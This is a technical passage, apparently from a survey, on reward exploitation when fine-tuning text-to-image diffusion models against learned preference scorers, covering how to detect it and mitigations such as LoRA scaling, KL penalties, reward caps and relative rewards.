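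With such a scorer, training can begin the backward pass at any step. *CoRe* (2026) describes the procedure for a flow-matching video generator. The sampler runs from pure noise to the chosen step without gradients, the generator takes one differentiable step, and the reward model scores the resulting latent at its current noise level. The gradient passes through one generator call and not through the decoder, which saves considerable computation when every sample has many frames. But the scorer works only with latents of the kind it was trained on, so a generator with a different encoder needs a new scorer.

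The generator can exploit these scorers too. In the *CoRe* experiments, when the reward model stayed fixed, the scores of generated videos rose while other measures declined. *CoRe* therefore updates the reward model during training, using real videos noised to the same level for comparison.

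## Recognising when the generator exploits the reward model

The *CoRe* result is an example of reward exploitation, also called reward hacking or over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score rises without a matching rise in what the score stands for. Some definitions are narrower. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses the term only when people judge the higher-scoring images to be worse. Under the broader definition, exploitation can begin while people still prefer the new images, if the score rises much faster than their preference does.

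### Why a higher score can mean a worse picture

A reward model learns from pictures that annotators compared, so its scores are most reliable for similar pictures. Fine-tuning moves the generator's output away from those pictures. In Clark and colleagues' HPSv2 comparison, the eight untuned generators had average scores between 0.24 and 0.28, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 0.27. DRaFT-1 raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's average to 0.35, well above that of any untuned generator, so scores at that level are largely extrapolation.

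Following the gradient also combines many small changes that each have a negligible effect on the score. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. Suppose each number runs from 0 to 1, and the score has a slope of only 0.0001 with respect to each. Shifting every number by one brightness level out of 255, always in the direction that raises the score, then adds 786,432 × 0.0001 / 255 ≈ 0.31 to the score. A person would hardly notice the change. Adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer, work this way. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) treats reward exploitation as the same phenomenon.

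A generator uses the same weights for every prompt and starting noise, so it can't adjust every pixel of every image freely. Training therefore favours changes that raise the score across many images, such as a texture or a colour scheme. Clark and colleagues showed this by giving Stable Diffusion prompts for a bear, a dog or a mouse and rewarding it when ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, assigned a high probability to "cat". The fine-tuned generator left the animals' shapes mostly unchanged but gave them cat-like textures. ResNet-50 relies heavily on texture, and fine-tuning exploited that weakness.

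Kim and Sim tried to measure how vulnerable a reward model is at a given set of images. Their sharpness indicator is the average of

r(x) − min r(x + δ), over all changes δ shorter than ρ

which they approximate by taking one step of length ρ against the gradient. A high value means that a small change to the image can lower the score a lot. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-K and found that sharpness correlated negatively with two scorers that the training did not use, −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. This fits the adversarial explanation but is weak evidence for it. They tracked these quantities over the course of training, and any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate, whether or not one causes the other.

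Images can also deteriorate in ways that do not affect the score. Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025), in *ReDiF*, point out that a scorer built on an image encoder does not respond, to first order, to changes that leave the encoder's output the same. There are many such changes, because an encoder's output has far fewer numbers than an image. Once other changes can do little more to raise the score, training can make these ones without lowering it. When they continued a Stable Diffusion run well past its planned 20 epochs, structured artifacts had appeared by epoch 35, and the reward did not penalise them.

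Maximising reward would reduce variety even if the reward model made no errors. Suppose the best image for a prompt scores 1.00 and a very different one scores 0.99. A generator that produces each half the time averages 0.995, so it can raise its average by dropping the second image. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) proves that this loss of variety is unavoidable when training maximises expected reward without restriction.

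Clark and colleagues had instead attributed the collapse to deficient rewards. They tried to prevent it by randomly switching off up to 95% of the units in the aesthetic classifier. This failed because averaging over random versions of a reward only creates a new reward with its own best image, so the proof still applies. But they were partly right about the rewards. If the reward were accurate and took the prompt into account, the highest-scoring picture would not be the same for every prompt, though there could still be only one for each.

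### What exploitation looks like

The clearest case of collapse in the DRaFT experiments came from fine-tuning on 45 animal prompts with the aesthetic predictor as the reward. The images improved at first, then converged on very similar high-scoring pictures. The predictor doesn't receive the prompt, so its score doesn't favour relevance or variety.

Excessive detail is another common sign. Clark and colleagues' model trained on three combined rewards sometimes drew elaborate pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) reports over-detailed images with high-frequency noise from both ReFL and DRaFT. Prompts for simple drawings help detect this problem because extra detail is then an error rather than a matter of taste.

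When Clark and colleagues used CLIP similarity as the reward for the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", the CLIP score increased, but image quality fell after many training steps. CLIP similarity measures how well an image fits a text, so image quality can fall without lowering the score.

Fine-tuned with HPSv2 as the reward, the generator made more colourful and less photorealistic images, but the score did not reflect the lost photorealism. On the benchmark's photo prompts, DRaFT-1 raised HPSv2 from 0.273 to 0.340. This gain of 0.067 is somewhat smaller than the gains of 0.077 to 0.083 on animation, concept art and paintings, but a developer who looked only at the score would conclude that the photographs had improved a great deal.

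Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, catalogued such failures more systematically. They used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro, a generator that builds images from discrete tokens, with four rewards: HPSv2, an object detector, a model that judges how well the image matches the prompt, and HPSv2 combined with the detector. Training on HPSv2 produced over-saturated colours, while training on the detector or the prompt-matching model produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly reports that diffusion models trained only on GenEval often produced images without a background.

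Fine-tuning on any of Hong and colleagues' four rewards also produced structural errors, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with a flawed and a flawless image for the same prompt. ImageReward gave the flawless image the higher score in 68% of pairs, counting ties as half. HPSv2 did so in 53% and the aesthetic predictor in 42%. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so HPSv2 was not measurably better than chance, and the aesthetic predictor may even have favoured the flawed images. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

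Training on the same reward can make a weak generator's images more realistic and a stronger generator's images less so. Hong and colleagues trained two sizes of Janus-Pro on HPSv2 and had GPT-4o, a vision-language model, rate the images. Aesthetic ratings rose for both, but realism rose from 0.36 to 0.45 for the one-billion-parameter model and fell from 0.55 to 0.47 for the seven-billion-parameter model. Much of the early evidence on direct reward backpropagation comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, so it may understate the problem for today's generators, which have less room for genuine improvement.

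### Checking a training run

Developers can't rely on the training reward to decide when to stop training. Tighkhorshid and colleagues found that it stayed high or kept rising after the images had stopped improving. Developers should save checkpoints throughout the run and compare each one with the original model on prompts not used in training, including some that ask for photographs and some that ask for plain drawings.

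1. **Score the images with held-out rewards.** Exploitation is likely from the point where the training reward keeps rising while the held-out rewards level off or fall.
2. **Measure variety across seeds.** For each prompt, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TMPO*, generate ten images and average the logarithm of the distance between the latents in all 45 pairs. The logarithm makes near-duplicates count heavily, since a pair that is 100 times closer than the others contributes 4.6 less to the sum. Noisy textures can increase these distances too, so a developer should also look at the ten images side by side.
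3. **Measure the distance from the original model.** Both models should start from the same noise and prompt. One simple measure is the squared difference between their noise predictions, which Clark and colleagues used as a penalty. A large distance is not a fault in itself, but if the distance grows while held-out rewards stay flat, the generator is changing without improving.
4. **Run a compositional test such as GenEval.** Preference scorers are a poor substitute. Su and colleagues tested them on Winoground, where the scorer has to choose between two captions that arrange the same things differently. CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 all chose correctly between 54% and 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.
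5. **Ask people to compare images without telling them which model made which.** Zhang and colleagues used 400 prompts with the same seed for both models, and five raters judged each pair. Counting each prompt as one observation gives a standard error of up to 2.5 points, so a win rate of 52% would mean little. Raters should judge realism separately, because they may like vivid colours in a picture that no longer looks like a photograph.

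### What a held-out reward can show

Clark and colleagues' DRaFT-1 results show how much of a gain can be specific to one scorer. The table gives average HPSv2 scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 after different kinds of training.

| Training reward | Training prompts | HPSv2 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.2695 | |
| HPSv2 | HPSv2 training set | 0.3467 | 0.077 |
| HPSv2 | Pick-a-Pic | 0.3332 | 0.064 |
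| PickScore | HPSv2 training set | 0.2875 | 0.018 |

The gain shrank by about a sixth when the prompts changed and by more than three quarters when the reward changed. The generator had therefore adapted to the scorer much more than to the prompts. A comparison with an untuned model also suggests that the gain of 0.077 overstates the improvement in the images. SDXL Base 0.9, a much larger generator, scores 0.2773, only 0.008 above Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the scores measured image quality accurately, fine-tuning would have improved the images about ten times as much as switching to SDXL.

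Exploitation may account for less than three quarters of the gain. HPSv2 and PickScore were trained on judgments from different people, so part of the difference may reflect real preferences of the HPSv2 annotators that PickScore doesn't capture. The gain of 0.018 is also substantial, at more than twice the difference between the two untuned models.

Even the 0.018 may overstate the real improvement, because PickScore and HPSv2 were both fine-tuned from the same CLIP network, and fine-tuning adjusts a network's features without replacing them. A texture that moves a feature both scorers inherited can raise both scores whether or not people like it. It is more informative when one score falls while the other rises, because a shared error can't easily explain that.

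ImageReward is a better check on a generator trained with HPSv2 because it starts from BLIP, although Clark and colleagues describe it as a fine-tuned CLIP model. HPSv3, which starts from a vision-language model, is another option. But reward models with different backbones can still make the same errors. ImageReward is as weak on spatial relations as the CLIP-based scorers, and it failed to score the flawless image higher in about a third of Hong and colleagues' pairs. Held-out rewards can reveal exploitation but can't rule it out, so the compositional test and the human comparison are also needed.

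### Do reward gradients exploit more than policy gradients?

*Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) states that optimising with the reward's gradient carries a higher risk of reward hacking than optimising with its value alone. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) attributes over-optimisation in direct methods, which use the reward's gradient, to the brittleness of that gradient. It attributes over-optimisation in reinforcement learning to a tendency to concentrate on a few high-reward outcomes.

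Tighkhorshid and colleagues give the most detailed argument, which is that direct backpropagation follows the scorer's gradient exactly at every image, including in directions that raise the score without improving the picture. A policy gradient only compares the scores of whole samples, and the noise that the sampler adds at each step smooths out small-scale variation in the score.

For a one-dimensional example of this blurring, suppose the score is x + 0.1 sin(100x), a genuine upward trend with a fine ripple. The trend has a slope of 1, but the slope of the score varies between −9 and 11. If the sampler adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to x, the slope of the average score is within 0.0001 of 1, so the generator can no longer exploit the ripple.

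But the blurring comes from the sampler, not from how the developer estimates the gradient. As Tighkhorshid and colleagues acknowledge, both methods estimate the same gradient on average if they use the same noise-adding sampler. Direct methods usually run on deterministic samplers, so in practice they lack this protection. Policy-gradient estimates are also much noisier, which slows all learning, including the discovery of shortcuts. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT raised aesthetic scores more than 200 times as fast as DDPO, a policy-gradient method.

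A generator can exploit the reward model even when training doesn't use the reward's gradient. All the failures in Hong and colleagues' catalogue come from reinforcement learning, and the late artifacts in the *ReDiF* run also appeared under a policy gradient. Li and colleagues ran a small experiment with several separate groups of high-reward outcomes. The policy-gradient method GRPO collapsed to one group, even with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

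Zhang and colleagues come closest to a comparison at equal reward. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with 1.5 million prompts until each method converged, then had people compare the results. The scores are for DiffusionDB prompts, and the rank is among five methods.

| Method | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Human preference rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.170 | 5.783 | |
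| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |

DRaFT and the policy gradient reached almost the same training reward, but the policy gradient had the better aesthetic score and human ranking. This doesn't establish that reward gradients harm image quality more for the same gain in reward, because Zhang and colleagues added the original denoising loss to their policy-gradient training to prevent over-optimisation, and that loss could account for the difference. ReFL also uses reward gradients and reached a far higher ImageReward score, yet its aesthetic score was above the original model's, so DRaFT's lower aesthetic score isn't an inevitable result of using the gradient.

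The experiments in *ReDiF* hold more of the setup constant. Tighkhorshid and colleagues trained generators to match a slower teacher model in fewer steps, using either a policy gradient or direct backpropagation, with the same reward, starting weights and number of epochs. They measured quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a CLIP-based reward, the policy gradient reached an FID of 27.4 and direct backpropagation 31.8.

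Before training, the five-step model scored 31.5, so direct backpropagation had barely changed its quality. This could equally mean exploitation or that the method had learned little, and the two methods weren't compared at the same reward. The direct method also used a truncated gradient and a deterministic sampler. On ImageNet the gaps were smaller, 2.9 points with the CLIP reward and 1.2 with a four-encoder reward, and the policy-gradient results varied between seeds by about 2.0 and 1.6 points respectively.

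*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* offers indirect support for the view that gradients mainly make exploitation faster. It compares runs with and without a penalty for diverging from the original model. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but runs that had reached comparable rewards showed similar exploitation. If that holds more generally, exploitation depends more on the reward a generator has reached than on how quickly it got there. However, the comparison tested the effect of a penalty, not of changing the kind of gradient.

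No controlled comparison seems to have settled whether reward gradients make exploitation worse or only make it happen sooner. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) removes two possible confounders by running DDPO and AlignProp on the same Stable Diffusion 1.4 model and training LoRA weights with both. A full test would also use the same noise-adding sampler and regularisation for both methods, and plot human preference against both the training reward and the distance from the original model. If the two methods' curves coincided, reward gradients would only make exploitation happen sooner. Until such a test is done, it is better to compare the methods at equal reward than after an equal number of updates, because the same number of updates will usually push the score much further with reward gradients.

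## Limiting exploitation during and after training

If exploitation depends mainly on how far training has raised the reward, developers can limit it by raising the reward less. They can do this after a run has finished, by picking an earlier checkpoint or by moving the weights part of the way back towards the original model. Both methods take very little compute, so they are worth trying before changing the loss or the reward, which usually requires a new run.

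### Stopping early and scaling back

Early stopping means saving checkpoints during training and keeping the one that does best on held-out tests. Storage is rarely a problem with LoRA. The 800,000 weights that AlignProp trains take up about 3 MB per checkpoint, whereas a full copy of the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev takes up 24 GB in 16-bit format. Most of the work is generating and judging images from each checkpoint. Checkpoints also have to be frequent enough to capture the model before it over-optimises. In one of the AlignProp comparisons, ReFL had over-optimised the aesthetic score by the 14th update, so a developer who saved the weights every 100 updates would have had no checkpoint from before that point.

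LoRA scaling keeps the final checkpoint but weakens its effect. When generating images, the developer multiplies the term that LoRA adds to each layer by a scale s:

Wx + s BAx

Multiplying the LoRA weights by s gives the fine-tuned model at s = 1 and the original at s = 0. Clark and colleagues found that values in between blend smoothly between the two, and they suggest that users could adjust s much as they now adjust prompt guidance. They set s to 0.75 for their model trained on three rewards, and Wu and colleagues used 0.7 for the SDXL model they trained with DRTune. Neither value will suit every run, because a longer run or a higher learning rate leaves larger LoRA weights to scale down.

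The scale s should apply to the product BA, because multiplying both A and B by 0.75 would scale the product by about 0.56. A developer who trained all the weights can do the equivalent by setting each one to θ_original + s(θ_tuned − θ_original).

### A penalty for leaving the original model

A penalty limits the movement during training instead. Clark and colleagues added this term to the loss:

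β ‖ε_θ(x_1, c) − ε_original(x_1, c)‖²

The penalty for drifting from the original model is the squared difference between the noise predictions of the fine-tuned and original models at the last sampling step, multiplied by a strength β. It comes from the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two Gaussian denoising steps with the same variance, the KL divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their means, and therefore to the squared difference between the noise predictions.

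The penalty adds one forward pass to an update that already has at least 50. With LoRA it doesn't need a second copy of the network, since switching off the added matrices gives the original network's prediction. The main drawback is that the developer has to choose β before training. In the large DRaFT setting, trying five values would take 640 chip-hours, while a single run of 128 chip-hours provides every checkpoint for early stopping and every scale for LoRA scaling.

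Clark and colleagues compared the three measures by training with DRaFT-LV on HPSv2 and checking how well the gains carried over to PickScore. LoRA scaling worked better than both early stopping and the penalty. They show this in a graph but don't quantify the advantage in the text or explain it. The reason may be that an early checkpoint contains only what the generator learns quickly, whereas a scaled-down final checkpoint keeps a share of everything it learned.

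The comparison is reason enough to try LoRA scaling first, but it has two weaknesses. PickScore and HPSv2 share a CLIP backbone, so a method could do well on this test without fixing the errors they have in common. The penalty also covered only the last step, so the early steps, which decide the composition, could change without adding to it directly. A penalty on all the steps might have done better, although the *Explicit Critic Guidance* experiments suggest that a penalty mostly slows training.

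### Changing the penalty's strength while sampling

*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a separate model for each penalty strength. The developer trains once, at strength β, then mixes the tuned and original models during sampling to approximate a run at another strength.

The idea rests on a property of KL penalties. Training at strength β would ideally turn the original distribution p into p · exp(r/β), up to a normalising constant. Suppose the developer combines the two distributions by raising the original to the power 1 − λ and the tuned one to the power λ:

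p^(1−λ) · (p · exp(r/β))^λ = p · exp(λr/β)

Mixing a model trained at strength β using λ gives what training at strength β/λ would ideally have produced. For example, a model trained at β = 2,000 and mixed using λ = 0.4 approximates one trained at β = 5,000.

Nobody can compute this mixture directly for finished images, so DeRaDiff applies it at each denoising step, which is an approximation. With a sampler that adds noise, each model's step is a Gaussian. If the two Gaussians have the same variance, their mixture has that variance too, and its mean is

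(1 − λ) μ_original + λ μ_tuned

Each mean depends linearly on the predicted noise, so this amounts to mixing the two noise predictions. DeRaDiff therefore closely resembles LoRA scaling, but it blends the network's outputs instead of its weights. It requires more computation at generation time because both models have to run at every step.

Manujith and colleagues trained SDXL at six strengths from 500 to 10,000 and used each model to imitate those trained at higher strengths, which gave 15 pairs. On 500 prompts, the imitation's mean PickScore differed from the retrained model's by 0.00035 on average and by 0.0011 at most. The average error is small relative to the mean score of 0.23, but it is a quarter of the scores' standard deviation of 0.0014. DeRaDiff should be accurate enough to narrow the range of strengths, and a developer can then confirm the chosen strength with one training run.

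Setting λ above 1 imitates a weaker penalty than the one used in training. In the paper's examples, this eventually produced artifacts like those of reward exploitation. Manujith and colleagues warn that the mixture's variance may then stop being positive. That can't happen when the two models have the same variance σ², because the inverse of the mixture's variance is (1 − λ)/σ² + λ/σ² = 1/σ² for every λ. The artifacts are therefore more likely to come from pushing the mean beyond what either model would predict.

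These experiments used DiffusionDPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected images and has an explicit β. Most direct reward backpropagation has no KL penalty, so there is no β for λ to rescale. A developer can still mix the two predictions and judge the images, but can't use the formula to tell which training run the result corresponds to.

### The pre-training loss and averaged weights

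Another way to restrain the generator is to keep training it on real images. ReFL does this by including the pre-training loss on 625,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, selected for their aesthetic scores. This requires a suitable dataset, but each image needs only one forward and one backward pass and no sampling chain, so the extra training uses less than a tenth of the compute for the reward updates.

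Unlike the penalty, which keeps the generator close to its earlier behaviour, this loss pulls it towards the dataset. If developers have already tuned the generator on carefully chosen pictures, training it on a more ordinary dataset could undo some of that work.

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues didn't test ReFL without the pre-training loss, so the loss's contribution is unknown. Liang and colleagues omitted this loss when they ran ReFL on FLUX.1-dev, reasoning that averaging the weights was enough to prevent overfitting.

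The averaging is an exponential moving average. After every update, the averaged weights become 0.995 times their old value plus 0.005 times the current weights, and the developer generates images with the averaged weights. Averaging is usually described as a way to smooth out noise in training, but in a run this short it also works much like LoRA scaling. If the average starts from the original weights and the decay stays at 0.995, the original weights still make up 0.995^300, or 22%, of the average after 300 updates. If the weights also moved at a steady rate, the averaged model would be only about halfway between the original and final weights.

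Wang and colleagues used the same decay for runs of 250 to 300 updates. Anyone who copies these settings but generates images with the unaveraged weights may therefore get a much more heavily tuned model than the published one. Extending the run has a similar effect, because the starting weights make up less of the average after each update.

### Capping the reward

A cap stops training on images that already score well. Liang and colleagues use a hinge loss for this:

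loss = max(0, λ − r)

This λ is a score, unrelated to DeRaDiff's mixing weight. Below λ, the gradient is the same as with the plain loss −r, and above λ it is zero, so training concentrates on the lower-scoring images. The cap requires no extra computation.

The cap also has no effect unless some images reach it. Wang and colleagues set the cap, λ, to 0.55 for HPSv2.1, but the highest average score among their trained models was 0.4387. An image would have had to score 0.11 above that average to reach the cap, and for most of their methods, training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved the score by less than that. For almost every image, the loss was probably just a constant minus the reward.

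Liang and colleagues tested four caps on FLUX.1-dev, with HPSv2.1 as the training reward.

| Cap λ | HPSv2.1 | HPSv3 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.3078 | 13.50 | 22.79 | 1.05 |
| 0.35 | 0.3860 | 15.36 | 23.47 | 1.35 |
| 0.55 | 0.4092 | 15.77 | 23.71 | 1.51 |
| 0.75 | 0.4091 | 15.73 | 23.71 | 1.48 |
| 0.95 | 0.4023 | 15.73 | 23.51 | 1.39 |

They conclude that 0.55 is the best compromise and that higher caps hurt the held-out scores by making optimisation too aggressive. The numbers don't support this well. Raising the cap from 0.75 to 0.95 can only change the gradient of images that score above 0.75, and a model that averages 0.41 seems unlikely to produce many of those. Yet the scores fall most between these two caps. More likely, the three runs with the higher caps were effectively the same experiment, and the differences between them are random variation.

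If so, the table is rare evidence that results vary widely between runs. The HPSv2.1 score differs by 0.0069 between the caps of 0.55 and 0.95. That is nearly as large as FlowBP-Lagrange's lead over LeapAlign on the same generator (0.0071), and more than twice the improvement that the nested gradient gave LeapAlign (0.0028). Differences of this size between methods need repeated runs to be reliable.

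The cap of 0.35 clearly took effect, although the average ended above it because images below the cap kept changing weights that all images share. This run kept 77% of the 0.55 run's gain in HPSv2.1, 82% in HPSv3, 74% in PickScore and 66% in ImageReward. The held-out scores thus fell roughly in line with the training reward, as they might after a shorter run. There is no sign that the cap removed exploitation while preserving real improvement, although 300 updates may be too few to show such a benefit.

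The caps for the other reward models differ in the same way. The PickScore cap was 0.4 and the trained model averaged 0.258, so the cap was again out of reach. The HPSv3 cap was 13.5 and the trained model averaged 12.59, so many of the images may have exceeded it. Liang and colleagues report no comparison of different caps for HPSv3, although it would be more informative there.

A developer who uses a cap should log the share of training images that score above it, because the cap has no effect if that share stays at zero. A reasonable starting value for the cap is the best score among, say, 16 images per prompt from the original model, averaged over many prompts. The reward model's training data is more likely to include images of that standard than images that score higher. This rule of thumb would need checking against held-out scores.

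### Combining rewards, or the models trained on them

Training on a weighted sum of several reward models makes it harder to exploit any one of them, because a change that raises only one model's score adds less to the total. The extra computation is modest because the software sums the reward models' gradients at the pixels, so the generator still needs only one backward pass. However, all the reward models have to fit in memory.

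The weights mainly correct for differences in scale between the scorers. Clark and colleagues used weights of 2 for HPSv2 and 0.05 for the aesthetic predictor, so a full point on the aesthetic scale counts as much as 0.025 on HPSv2. A developer can make a sensible first guess by measuring each scorer's gradient with respect to the pixels over a few batches, then adjust the weights by looking at images.

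Shen and colleagues object that combining rewards only balances one bias against another. They report that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed areas, and they mention the use of CLIP's preference for dark images to offset HPSv2.1's preference for saturated ones. The objection is partly right, because opposite errors can cancel only at the right weights, and an error that all the scorers share doesn't cancel at all. The three-reward DRaFT model still produced elaborate images when the prompt asked for simple ones.

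Once a scorer is part of the training reward, it can no longer serve as an independent check on the result. MixGRPO, a policy-gradient method trained on HPSv2.1, PickScore and ImageReward together, has the highest ImageReward score (1.62) in Liang and colleagues' comparison, but that only shows that the training worked. On UnifiedReward, which it was not trained on, its prompt-matching score was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for the unchanged generator. A developer should set aside at least one scorer with a different backbone before choosing which scorers to train on.

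Clark and colleagues tried without success to prevent collapse to a single picture by rewarding differences between images in the same batch. To save computation, they compared each image only with its counterpart in the reversed batch, which gives 2 pairs for a batch of four instead of all 6. They tried both the plain distance between pixels and LPIPS, a distance based on a neural network's features. A large weight on LPIPS made the images more varied but lowered the aesthetic score and led to overly stylised pictures. This is itself a kind of exploitation, since exaggerating the style is an easy way to make two images differ. Their other attempt, dropout in the aesthetic classifier, also failed.

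A developer can also train one model for each reward and combine the LoRA weights afterwards:

a θ_PickScore + b θ_HPSv2

Clark and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for a and b, and got smooth transitions between the two styles. Prabhudesai and colleagues report that weighted averages of their fine-tuned models maximise combinations of the corresponding rewards. Averaging takes one training run per reward, but afterwards the developer can change the balance without further training, and generation is no slower. Running the models side by side and adding their predictions would multiply the generation time by the number of models.

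Averaging models trained with different scorers may also reduce exploitation. Suppose each model's change to the weights is a shared improvement plus an error specific to its scorer, u + e_1 and u + e_2. Their average is u + e_1/2 + e_2/2, which keeps the whole improvement and halves each error. This is only approximate for real networks, and averaging would not reduce errors common to both scorers, which would be part of u. With coefficients a = b = 1 instead, the errors remain at full strength and the combined model can be further from the original than either of its parts. As with scaling, the developer should combine the products BA, because averaging the A and B matrices separately creates cross terms that neither run trained.

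### Scoring one image under two wordings

In SRPO, Shen and colleagues score each image twice with the same reward model, once with a desirable phrase in front of the prompt and once with an undesirable one, and use the difference between the scores as the reward. To make images more realistic, for example, the phrases could be "Realistic photo" and "CG Render".

The method suits scorers like HPSv2.1 and PickScore, whose score is proportional to the inner product of an image vector f(x) and a text vector. If C_1 and C_2 are the text vectors for the two wordings, the relative reward is

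f(x) · C_1 − f(x) · C_2 = f(x) · (C_1 − C_2)

A change that raises both scores equally does not affect the reward, which is the difference between them. Suppose an image scores 0.30 with the desirable wording and 0.27 with the undesirable wording, for a reward of 0.03. Making the picture redder might raise both scores by 0.02, which would leave the reward at 0.03, so training would not push the model toward redder images. More natural skin might raise the first score by 0.01 and lower the second by 0.01, which would increase the reward to 0.05.

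The subtraction removes useful signals as well. Both wordings contain the prompt, so an image that leaves out a requested object may lose about the same amount on each score. This fits the automatic results, where SRPO slightly lowered FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score. Shen and colleagues also give a weighted version that keeps some of the ordinary reward:

f(x) · (C_2 + k(C_1 − C_2))

Here the part that the two wordings have in common keeps its normal weight, and k determines how strongly the difference counts.

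In the full method, the two scores also come from different noise levels. Direct-Align, which recovers a clean image from known noise, lets the developer apply the reward while removing noise and the penalty while adding it. Shen and colleagues found that simply subtracting the scores made images slightly less realistic and textured but was still competitive. The relative reward should therefore work with other training methods.

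SRPO has the strongest human evaluation of any method in this section. It raised the share of FLUX.1-dev's images rated excellent overall from 5.3% to 29.4%, and with 500 prompts the standard error of each percentage is about two points. Training took 5.3 GPU-hours, compared with 16 for ReFL and 24 for DRaFT-LV.

The automatic scores did not reflect this. The average HPSv2.1 score was 0.289 both before and after training, and ImageReward barely moved. PickScore rose from 22.67 to 23.04, about as much as it did with Direct-Align, whose images people liked far less.

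The phrases can specify realism, which the annotators also rated, so Shen and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would achieve the same thing. They added realism-related words to 200 photo prompts for the unchanged generator, and SRPO's images were still clearly better. The result depends on knowing in advance what is wrong with the images, because a pair of phrases about realism gives no particular protection against duplicated limbs or missing objects.

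The reward model must also have learned what the phrases mean. The best results came from words that are common in its training prompts, such as "painting". "Cyberpunk" is rarer, and training with it produced grid-like artifacts and images that people mostly rated about the same as the original model's. Combining a rare word with common ones helped, as in the comic style, which used "anime", "comic" and "digital painting" together.

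An aesthetic predictor takes no prompt that could be reworded, so Shen and colleagues instead add a little noise to the image and train on the difference between the scores of the clean and noisy versions. The predictor may score a noisy image inaccurately, but its general biases affect both scores and partly cancel. Their sample images show fewer signs of exploitation than those produced by training on the predictor alone.

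## Training towards a reward-weighted distribution

A KL penalty on the whole distribution of images keeps a generator near the original model and specifies which images it should make, and how often. Early stopping, weight scaling and reward caps also keep the generator near the original model, but they don't specify a target distribution. The KL penalty's target has a simple formula, and several methods use reward gradients to train towards it.

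### The penalised objective and its optimum

For one prompt, let p_original be the original model's distribution of images and p the fine-tuned model's. Pure maximisation makes the average reward, E_p[r], as large as possible. Its optimum is a single highest-scoring image, as in the collapse that Clark and colleagues saw. The penalised objective is

E_p[r] − β KL(p ‖ p_original)

The KL divergence is the average of log p(x) − log p_original(x) over images drawn from p. Putting both terms under one average gives

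−β E_p[ log p(x) − log( p_original(x) exp(r(x)/β) ) ]

Now define p*(x) = p_original(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective becomes

β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the optimum is p*, the reward-weighted distribution.

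Suppose 90% of the original model's images are ordinary, with reward 0, and 10% are striking, with reward 1. Maximising reward alone raises the share of striking images to 100%. With β = 0.5, the weights are 0.9 × e^0 = 0.9 for ordinary images and 0.1 × e^2 = 0.74 for striking ones, so the striking share is 0.74/1.64, or about 45%. This mixture scores 0.25 on the penalised objective, compared with 0.10 for the unchanged model and −0.15 for a model that makes only striking images. The striking share would be 23% with β = 1 and 86% with β = 0.25. Multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

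*Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that a very small penalty still differs from no penalty. As β shrinks towards zero, the target concentrates on the highest-scoring image that the original model can produce. With β = 0, the optimum can be any array of pixels, including one that looks nothing like a natural image.

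### A penalty on every denoising step

KL(p ‖ p_original) cannot be computed directly, because the probability of a finished image depends on every sampling chain that could have led to it. Uehara and colleagues instead treat the change that fine-tuning makes to each step of the chain as a control input and penalise its size, an approach called entropy-regularised control.

The approach needs a sampler that adds noise. The KL divergence for one Gaussian step is then the squared distance between the two models' means, divided by twice their shared variance. Summing this over all steps and averaging over chains gives the KL divergence between the two distributions of whole chains, which is at least as large as the divergence between the two distributions of finished images. At the optimum the two divergences are equal if the distribution of the starting noise can change too, so the penalty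 on chains leads to the same reward-weighted distribution.

Every part of this objective is differentiable, so a developer can run the chain, add up the penalty along the way, subtract β times the total from the reward and backpropagate. The penalty is the only addition to plain full backpropagation, and it covers every step, whereas DRaFT's covers only the last. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) treats the theory rigorously and extends it to f-divergences, a family of measures that includes KL.

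### The bias from fixed starting noise

Ordinary fine-tuning can't change the starting noise, which always comes from the same Gaussian. In the example, suppose that half of all starting noises lead only to ordinary images, and the other half lead to striking ones 20% of the time. The overall share of striking images is still 10%. With β = 0.5, training raises the share in the second half from 20% to 65%, but the share in the first half stays at zero because reweighting can't increase a probability of zero. The overall share is then 32%, compared with 45% in the target.

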